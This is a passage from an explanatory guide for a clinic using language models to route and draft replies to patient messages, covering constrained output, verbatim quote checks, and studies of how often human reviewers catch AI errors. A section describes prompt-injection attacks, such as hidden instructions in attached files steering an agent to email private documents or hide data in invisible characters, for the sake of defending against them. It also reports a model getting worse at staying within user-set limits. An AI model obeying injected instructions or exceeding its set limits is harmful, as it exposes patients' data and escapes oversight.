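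Nguyen and colleagues blame much of the apparent loss on unequal comparisons, because researchers often changed the prompt along with the constraint. When they kept the prompt and expected format fixed, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free writing. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4 percent, came from ruling out impossible answers, for instance by allowing exactly four letters when a puzzle's solution has four. A closed list of labels likewise rules out impossible answers from the router. It isn't clear that unequal comparisons explain the 25.3 points that Llama lost.

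Most of these tests involve reasoning, while the router has to find things in a text. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) comes closer to this task by testing models that fill in the fields of a schema from a long report. With a 4-billion-parameter model, enforcing the schema raised the share of outputs that fit it by 3.1 points, but lowered the share of completely correct outputs by 4.1 points and the share of correct values by 2.2. Ahn and colleagues point out that a constraint can only remove tokens, so it can't supply a value that the model lacks. Training the model on examples of the task raised the share of completely correct outputs from 38 to 74 percent, so a clinic with a weak extractor may gain more from a better model than from a stricter grammar.

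Constraints did better in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026). On 100 tasks requiring JSON output, a grammar built from each task's own schema outperformed a general JSON grammar, which outperformed unconstrained output. The models worked from short instructions rather than long reports, which may explain some of the difference.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) shows that a fixed format can conceal wrong answers. Ray tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised the share of outputs in the right format from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and usable by a program barely changed, because many correct answers given without a schema were badly formatted. But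 the share of wrong answers in the right format rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent of all outputs.

Ray also had one of these models fill in calendar entries. Without enforcement, all 200 entries had the right format and 91.5 percent were correct. The share of correct entries fell to 48 percent with enforcement, and nearly all the errors were in the meeting length. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which no calendar program would reject.

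As a remedy, several of these works propose letting the model write freely first and constraining only the final answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, this raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15 to 39 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that this approach needs only 5 to 20 extra tokens. The clinic should test it before adopting it, because most models in tests by Wu and colleagues did worse on clinical text when asked to reason step by step. If it helps, the software should discard the free text once the label exists, so that no nurse mistakes that text for part of the patient's message.

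Limiting a large current model to a short list of labels probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The clinic can check this by running the same few hundred messages with and without the constraint and comparing how many labels are correct. Counting valid labels would reveal little, because close to 100 percent will be valid either way.

### The verbatim check

Constrained decoding can fix the form of a medicine's name without ensuring that the patient mentioned that medicine. For tools that return phrases, a *verbatim check* tests automatically whether each phrase occurs word for word in the source:

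1. Make copies of the source and of every returned phrase in which capital letters become small ones and repeated spaces become single ones.
2. Reject any empty phrase.
3. Search the source for each remaining phrase as an unbroken run of whole words, so that "ache" doesn't match "headache".
4. If the phrase is there, accept it and store its position, so that the nurse's screen can highlight it in the message.
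5. If it isn't there, reject it, record the rejection and ask the model once more for the exact wording.
6. If the second attempt also fails, mark the message for a person to read in full.

The first step should change the text as little as possible. Software that deletes punctuation, for example, would turn "2.5 mg" in a message into "25 mg".

Suppose that a patient writes "I stopped taking warfarin last week and my leg is swollen". Warfarin prevents blood clots, and a swollen leg can be a sign of one. The model returns three phrases:

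| Phrase | In the source word for word? | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warfarin" | Yes | Accepted | Only in part, since she has stopped taking it |
| "leg swollen" | No, she wrote "leg is swollen" | Rejected | No, the paraphrase is harmless |
| "heparin" | No | Rejected | Yes, she never mentioned this drug |

If the software dropped the rejected phrases, the nurse would see only the word "warfarin" and might well assume that the patient takes it. The check would have removed a fabrication, but also a correct finding. That finding is one of the two facts that make the message urgent, and the model had already lost the other. This is why the last two steps matter as much as the search.

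Harmless rejections are common. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 questions from veterinary practice and copy excerpts from research articles as support. The share of excerpts that occurred word for word in the cited article ranged from 94.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49.7 percent for Mistral Small 4. An automatic classifier labelled most of the other excerpts as faithful paraphrases or differences in formatting. By its count, only about 0.2 percent of Gemini's excerpts contained anything fabricated, compared with more than 14 percent of Mistral's, so nearly all rejections of Gemini's excerpts would have been false alarms. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, and a phrase of two or three words should be easier to copy.

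If the check also accepted quotes in which an ellipsis replaces some words in the middle, "I ... taking warfarin" would pass for the warfarin message, even though it reverses the meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept such quotes in *Verifiable by Construction*, which may be reasonable for guideline texts.

Their study also shows that a genuine quote may not fully support the claim it is attached to. Fourteen models answered 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to attach a verbatim quote to each claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0 percent of its claims, but a second model judged that the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. Most of the other quotes supported part of the claim, and searching the same guideline sections for better quotes raised the fully supported share to 85.1 percent. The guidelines therefore often supported the claims,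 but a reader couldn't tell that from the original quotes. If the clinic's drafting tool attaches quotes from the record to its sentences, the clinician still has to check that each quote supports the entire sentence.

Returning more text would be safer for the warfarin message. The software could number the sentences, have the model choose the numbers of the relevant ones, and then copy those sentences itself. The nurse would then see the patient's whole sentence, including "stopped". Kartáč and colleagues mention an earlier system that cites sources with pointers like these. Because the model only chooses from a closed list, the verbatim check becomes unnecessary. The model could still miss a relevant sentence, for example if a patient writes "I take warfarin" and adds in the next sentence that she gave it up last week.

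A verbatim check can also catch errors that a schema allows. Ray's calendar entry had a valid number in the right field, but "180" didn't appear in the request, so checking the number against the text would have exposed the error.

### Instructions hidden in a message

A model receives the clinic's instructions and the patient's message as a single text and may follow instructions in either. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into text the model will process, perhaps in white letters in an attached document. A patient can also do this by accident if she pastes website text that contains instructions.

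Narrowing the output limits what such an instruction can achieve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that searches files for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and can also send email, an instruction in a single file can make it send private documents to an attacker. In their safer design, a separate call to the model handles each file and can return only yes or no. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by sending a real invoice.

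In the clinic, hidden instructions in a message could get it labeled "urgent", but its author could have got the same label by writing "chest pain". The effect is limited to that message only if the router handles each message in a separate call. If it sorted a hundred messages together, instructions in one could lower the priority of the others.

Phrases copied from the message offer less protection against injected instructions than labels do, because an injected instruction appears word for word in the message and so passes the verbatim check. This hardly matters if only nurses read the phrases, but a second model that summarises the morning's phrases could follow the instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend fixed fields without free text for a chatbot that passes on patients' symptoms. These fields leave no room for an injected instruction, but a patient can still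 cause false entries, and any symptom without a field will be lost.

A drafting tool can still be attacked even if it isn't allowed to send anything. Hidden text could make it write misleading advice or put confidential data in the draft as invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant reader might miss data hidden this way. The clinic's software can at least delete invisible characters before anyone approves the draft. All of these conclusions come from reasoning about how each design works, so the clinic can't use them to estimate how often attackers try or succeed.

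### Length limits and instructions in the prompt

A length limit doesn't exclude any particular kind of error, since "stop the tablets" is only three words long. OpenAI recommends limiting input length to help prevent prompt injection. Output limits can help too in a narrow field, because it's hard to fit a working instruction into 30 characters. But they are risky for a list of medicines, since a cap of eight entries would cut off the ninth drug. An input cap could remove the last line of a long message, where the patient mentions that she is dizzy.

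An instruction such as "only return words from the message" is the easiest limit to add and the weakest. Zhang and colleagues told every model to quote word for word, then checked the result because "an instruction is not a guarantee". All of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed, compared with 69.0 percent of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So some models follow this instruction almost perfectly, but the clinic has to run a check to find out which ones, so it might as well keep the check.

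Newer models won't necessarily stay within their instructions more reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

A scope stated in a prompt is a weaker limit than a missing permission. An instruction never to send anything lowers the probability that the model will write a command to send, but rarely to zero. A patient's message can raise that probability again, because the model calculates it from all the text it is given. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero if the grammar doesn't contain the command. If the software has no function for sending, the probability no longer matters, because the command would have no effect.

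Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise consider a booking assistant open to every kind of prompt injection when it has full access to a calendar and only a prompt confines it to bookings. A second model that rejects off-topic requests helps somewhat, but it accepts or rejects each request as a whole, so a user can combine a genuine booking with a question about a colleague's diary.

The clinic still needs prompts, because no grammar can express that the router should prefer symptoms to pleasantries, and the clinic has to explain in words what makes a message urgent. It should use the prompt to improve the model's choices among the outputs the software permits, and put any rule that must never fail into the software.

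## Step 3: Measure how many errors reviewers catch

Even with these limits, the router can attach a wrong label, and the drafting tool can write a message that wrongly tells a patient to stop her tablets. Her safety then depends on the person who reviews the output. The *detection rate* is the share of the model's errors that review finds and corrects. The risk formula uses 1 minus this rate, which is the share of errors that review misses.

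The clinic has to plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. It can't get this number from its ordinary records, because a draft with an unnoticed error looks the same there as a correct one.

### Planting errors

A test could go like this:

1. Choose kinds of error from the clinic's list of harms and prepare several examples of each, preferably from mistakes the model has really made.
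2. For each faulty draft, write down what is wrong and what a reviewer would have to change. Have a second clinician confirm that the other drafts are correct.
3. Mix all the drafts in random order, without telling the reviewers which ones are faulty or how many there are.
4. Let the reviewers work on their usual screen and at their usual pace.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know who wrote which reply to compare the replies with the notes from the second step.
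6. Count the results separately for each kind of error.

*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial with physicians, contains similar rules. The researchers put the cases in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern, and the graders didn't know which physicians had received faulty advice. The errors had to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor. If the reviewers' material doesn't contain the facts that expose an error, missing it isn't evidence of inattention.

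*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI for patient messages, recommends using an inbox separate from live patient records. This protects patients, but the reviewers know that nobody is waiting for their answer. The clinic could instead plant errors in the live inbox, as long as the software blocks every planted draft after the clinician presses "send" and the patient still gets a real answer in time.

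For counting the results, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, use a table with two columns for what the AI got right and wrong, and two rows for what the reviewer decided. With invented numbers for 200 drafts, the clinic's table might look like this:

| | 20 faulty drafts | 180 correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts the content | 9 | 171 |
| Reviewer changes the content | 11 | 9 |

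Suppose that the reviewers noticed the error in all 11 of the faulty drafts they changed, but replaced it with another mistake in 3. They also made all 9 of the correct drafts they changed worse. Then:

- Share of errors noticed: 11 / 20 = 55 percent
- Detection rate: 8 / 20 = 40 percent
- Share of correct drafts spoiled: 9 / 180 = 5 percent

Beck and colleagues also calculate accuracy, but it is as uninformative here as it was for the router. These reviewers score (171 + 8) / 200 = 89.5 percent, while someone who approved everything without reading it would score 90 percent.

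The share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil matters most when the model is rarely wrong. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, these reviewers would remove 8 errors and add 49. The added errors may well be less serious, so it is worth recording what each one was.

Twenty faulty drafts are too few for a precise result. If reviewers correct 8 of the 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 22 to 61 percent. To get within 10 points either way, the clinic needs about 100 faulty drafts. At a realistic rate of 2 faulty drafts per 100, reviewers would have to read 5,000 drafts, so most tests contain far more errors than ordinary work does.

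### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues published a test of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician edited and "sent" AI-generated draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

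Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

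Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The error in the draft about the child was caught least often, by only five physicians. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

On average, the physicians missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, so the detection rate was 33.4 percent. The counts for the individual drafts give almost the same miss rate. Twenty physicians reviewed four faulty drafts each, and they missed the error in at least 13 + 13 + 13 + 15 = 54 of the 80 reviews, or 67.5 percent. In the invented example at the beginning, clinicians caught 15 of 20 drafts with false advice. At this simulation's detection rate, they would catch about 7, and 13 would reach patients.

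Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

The physicians' opinions were no better as a measure. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent (15 physicians) considered them safe to use, although at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty reply.

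With so few physicians, one third is a rough estimate. If 7 of 20 catch an error, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 18 to 57 percent. Pooling all 80 chances gives a narrower interval but overstates the precision, because they come from the same 20 physicians and the same four drafts. Four drafts also can't represent everything a model gets wrong, and the physicians knew that no patient would read their replies. But even 57 percent would be a poor rate for a clinic that relies on review to stop dangerous advice.

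The result should stay valid longer than the error rates of particular models, since it is about how people handle faulty text. But if newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Checking extracted numbers

Extraction should be easier to review, because the source is often short and contains the answer. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The rules for deciding were at the bottom of the screen. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control where the errors were. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

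Participants caught 82 percent of slips such as two confused digits. They caught about 77 percent of the errors in which the figure came from the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the definitions, even though the definitions were on the screen. Weighting the four kinds of error equally (with year and category separate) gives an average detection rate of about 67 percent, twice that of the physicians. But the two studies used different people, texts and errors, and detection rates differed more between easy and hard errors in this experiment than between the two studies.

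A verbatim check could have found most of the slips, but not a figure from the wrong year or one that broke the definitions. Participants were therefore best at finding errors that software can also find. When the clinic plants errors, it should use ones that its automatic checks miss, or it will overestimate what its reviewers add.

The participants also rejected correct figures. To recognise that the figure in one table was right, they had to know two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21 percent accepted it. Overall accuracy was between 66 and 68 percent, compared with the 57 percent they would have scored by rejecting all seven figures without looking.

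Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions, one of which was whether participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The half who had to do this rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and how long they took. The paper's abstract focuses on the missed errors. Whether the extra work makes review worse depends on whether missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct figure.

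The other two conditions made no clear difference. One was whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and the other was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, those with a negative view of it caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to like the technology, may miss errors when they evaluate systems. The clinic should therefore choose test reviewers from outside the team that built the drafting tool.

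All participants saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made alone. They also had no professional knowledge of emissions reporting, which probably explains part of the 31 percent.

### Physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

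The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given partly faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other group.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice diagnosed about 62 percent of the affected cases correctly (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). This isn't a detection rate, because some of the correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the error. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors. In a 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning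 Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points among 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, so how often people accept bad advice can change.

The trial showed that bad AI advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it couldn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, describes a simulation that made that comparison. Incorrect AI recommendations pushed the diagnostic accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline.

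The steepest fall in accuracy comes from a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

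### What the court cases count

Outside medicine, the best-known failures of review involve invented court cases. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, a count taken from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

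The number of recorded cases is rising quickly. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 American cases from the same database in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) has counted 100 cases in the United Kingdom, including suspected ones, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

None of these figures has a denominator. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, how many of those contained an invented case at first, or how often someone removed it before filing. If the number of AI-written filings doubled, the number of incidents could double even if reviewers were just as careful as before. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have started looking harder for invented cases.

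Charlotin's database also omits errors that everyone missed. It tracks legal decisions, so an error gets in only after someone has noticed it and a court has dealt with it (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). This probably affects which kinds of error are most common in it. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were citations of cases that don't exist, 26 percent misrepresented a real case and 20 percent were false quotations. An opponent can discover a non-existent case with one search, but has to read a real one to see that the brief misrepresents it, so the true share of misrepresented cases may be higher.

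The cases show that people sometimes sign documents without checking them, even when checking is easy. But most of the people involved were representing themselves (60 percent in the American cases), so the counts are weaker evidence about professional reviewers than you would think from the headlines about lawyers.

### Why reviewers miss errors

AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it seems to have several causes.

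Accepting an output usually takes less effort than rejecting it. Beck and colleagues borrow this idea from survey research, where people who check codes someone else assigned tend to save mental effort and assume there is some logic behind them. The participants who had to type in a correct value rejected fewer figures, as this explanation predicts.

Errors are also rare, which makes it hard to keep looking for them. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and note that complacency increases with a system's reliability. A better model could therefore lower the detection rate, but the application wouldn't necessarily become more dangerous. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 4 to 1 percent and the detection rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, the share of drafts with a missed error would still halve, from 1.6 to 0.8 percent.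 But the clinic could no longer rely on the 60 percent it had measured with the old model.

All of these tests used error rates far above realistic ones. The share of faulty items was 22 percent in the portal simulation, 30 percent for the later mammograms, 50 percent for the physicians given faulty advice and 57 percent for the scored emissions tables. A clinician who reviews 18 drafts a day, 2 percent of them faulty, would see a faulty one about every third day. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors at that rate than in the tests, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the emissions task, whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect had no effect on later answers, but three screens may be too few to make reviewers complacent.

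*Anchoring* means relying too heavily on the first suggestion one sees. A physician who has read a draft about stomach viruses may interpret the child's symptoms as signs of a stomach virus. Medical Economics lists two related explanations: physicians may assume the AI reached the same conclusion they did, and they may struggle to think of other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen. Anchoring would be especially harmful for omissions, since no sentence in the draft is wrong and the physician has to think of what is missing.

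Fluent writing may make this worse. NEJM Clinician describes a "fluency trap", and *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language leads people to trust a model too much, but found no study that tested this directly. People can also be misled without fluent writing, since the radiologists followed wrong suggestions that consisted only of a rating category. A keyword router's labels could mislead a nurse in the same way.

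Time pressure also affects how many errors reviewers catch, though the size of the effect is unclear. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Khera and colleagues, who expect clinicians' usual time pressure to compound errors from automation bias. In the emissions task, participants who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers had adjusted for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign anyone to work slowly, so this could reflect the kind of person who takes longer. Time pressure probably has more effect when output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a busy clinician who would have to open the patient's record to check a sentence has a good reason to skip the check.

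### Where reviewers do better

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used paid online workers, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their jobs, and all four studies that didn't find it were of this type. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

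This may explain part of the emissions result, but it doesn't explain the portal simulation well, because those physicians were doing a familiar task and still missed two thirds of the errors. However, the simulation had no real patients, and clinicians might be more careful when replying to one.

Reviewers might catch more errors in live use than in the simulation, where more than a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few of the AI's drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. If a clinician discards a draft, its errors can't reach the patient. But researchers in these pilots commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed and how long the messages were. Those measures don't show whether clinicians caught the errors, because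 the simulation showed that an edited draft can still contain the error.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers tested whether software could distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The software did little better than chance, which the researchers interpret as compelling evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence of whether physicians caught errors. If the chatbot was mostly right, physicians who accepted everything and physicians who checked everything could have written very similar notes.

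Other trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and the results vary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which the median score was 76 percent with access to a model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, so the physicians with access must have ignored much of its good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

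Clinicians can perform better overall with AI even if they catch very few of its errors. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. If only 2 percent of suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists reacted to them in the same way, their overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 79.7 + 0.02 × 19.8 = 78.5 percent. That is only 1.2 percentage points below their accuracy with correct suggestions, even though they would have followed most of the wrong ones. So a trial in which clinicians do better with AI than without it may only show that the AI is usually right.

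Review can even lower the overall result when the AI is much better than the reviewer. A JAMA essay of August 2026, summarised in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. Presumably the people overrule the AI in cases where it was right, which would appear in the clinic's table as spoiled drafts. The clinic may still have reason to keep its reviewers, because an average score weights every case equally. It may accept some spoiled routine replies to stop one that dismisses a child's ketoacidosis.

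Review seems to work best when the reviewer knows the subject and can find the error just by comparing the output with a short source. But a clinician who checks a draft for a missed diagnosis has to redo much of the original work while looking at someone else's answer.

The clinic can test whether the drafts cause reviewers to miss the dizziness by giving a second group of clinicians the same patient messages without drafts. If this group overlooks the dizziness about as often as the reviewers do, the drafts aren't the cause, and the clinic should look at workload or knowledge instead. If this group nearly always asks about it, the drafts are causing reviewers to miss something they would otherwise have seen.

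## Step 4: Arrange the review so that errors are found

If clinicians overlook the dizziness only when a draft is on the screen, the clinic should change how they review. It can decide who reviews drafts, what reviewers are allowed to do, and whether they read the message or form their own view before seeing the draft. It can also decide which items they confirm individually, how many drafts they get in an hour, and which drafts go to a second person. Most of these choices take staff time that the drafting tool was supposed to save.

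### Who reviews, and with what authority

Reviewers add most when they know something the model doesn't. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could chat with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. On questions of fact, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, without finding faults in its reasoning.

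The same paper cites a review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but not when the AI was better. The clinic should therefore send a draft about a medicine to someone who could have answered the message well without the tool. That person costs more per hour than a receptionist, so it makes sense for the receptionist to review drafts about opening hours.

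The reviewer also needs the authority to discard a draft, phone the patient or hold back a reply without asking anyone. Axon's Draft One writes draft police reports from body camera audio. Officers can discard a draft and give their reasons in a short survey, according to the *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The clinic could ask its reviewers for reasons too, and use them to extend its list of harms. Discarded drafts save no time, but judging staff by the share of drafts they use would encourage them to approve bad ones.

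### Source first, judgement second, draft last

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a Draft One error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer testing the tool on a past case caught the error. This is another lost negation, and nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reviewer can only find it by checking the source.

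Draft One displays the transcript next to the draft, and officers can open the recording from there. But when a police department creates a new user role, people with that role can by default read transcripts but not watch the video. They could check the draft against the transcript, but they couldn't find errors in the transcript itself. The clinic could make the same mistake by showing reviewers the patient's message but not her list of medicines.

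Showing the source first costs little, because the clinician has to read the message anyway. The software can keep the draft hidden until then.

Clinicians can also write down their own judgement before they see the draft. For the dizzy patient, a clinician might note "phone today, new tablets". At 15 seconds per message, this adds 25 minutes per hundred messages, but the clinician forms an opinion independently of the draft, and the software can flag any difference between the two.

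In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) similarly argues that officers should give their own account before they see any recording, because what people learn afterwards can change what they remember. An officer who begins with an AI draft may be unable to tell what he remembers from what he has just read. Stanley suggests that officers dictate the account and use software only to transcribe and tidy it.

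### What helped people doubt a wrong answer

Recording one's own view first doesn't prevent *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this, using two-answer questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75 percent.

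In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an answer with a probability, talked to the model, then answered again. Half of them also read two arguments written by a model beforehand, one for each answer. Separately, half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful for improving an AI's answers.

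Before talking to the model, participants were right 55 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards they were right 71 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference. The two arguments didn't improve accuracy overall either, but participants who had read them did better on the questions that the model got wrong, and not measurably worse on the others. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Participants who had read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities.

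In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave their own estimate, read the model's answer and reasoning, gave a new estimate and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. In the first wave of participants, the group with the list did significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a layperson. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were also right 73 percent of the time, so people who did twenty minutes of research were about as accurate with a model's answer as without one.

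Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when each correct answer earned them $15. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even if the conclusion didn't follow. A clinician could make the same mistake with a draft that gets the patient's medicine and dose right but the advice wrong.

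All participants who saw a model's answer had first given their own estimate, so the experiments can't show how much that step helps. They only show that it isn't enough for people who know little about the subject, whose first estimates were close to guesses. A clinician's own view of a dizzy patient should be more reliable. The models were old, but the finding about how people look for evidence probably still applies, and a better model would give them more correct details to find.

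For the clinic, the most promising of these measures is to show reasons for both sides, such as why a message might be urgent and why it might not be. But clinicians would then have more generated text to read, and some of it could be false.

### Confirming each item: the default judgments study

Software can also show the reviewer where to look. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on a task from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a court's decision for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so court staff usually have to find mistakes without help from the other side. The staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year.

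The researchers audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to a company that buys up old debts, and found many errors that the court had missed. In 4 percent of the cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 percent, the company had asked for too much, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected before the judgment.

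The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, which checks seven legal requirements. A case file has about 55 pages. For each point, the assistant does the following:

1. It retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the point.
3. The software searches for them in the original file, discards any that it can't find and replaces the rest with text copied directly from the file.
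4. The model uses only this evidence to write a short explanation and a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".
5. The reviewer sees all of this, can open the original page with the passage highlighted, and decides.

The third step is a slightly looser version of the verbatim check, because it ignores small differences in spelling and spacing.

In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys, and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave half the groups' members access to the assistant, while the others saw the same website without it. Three trained research assistants had judged each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

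Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements, a relative gain of 6.0 percent, and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. The table gives accuracy and time saved in percent.

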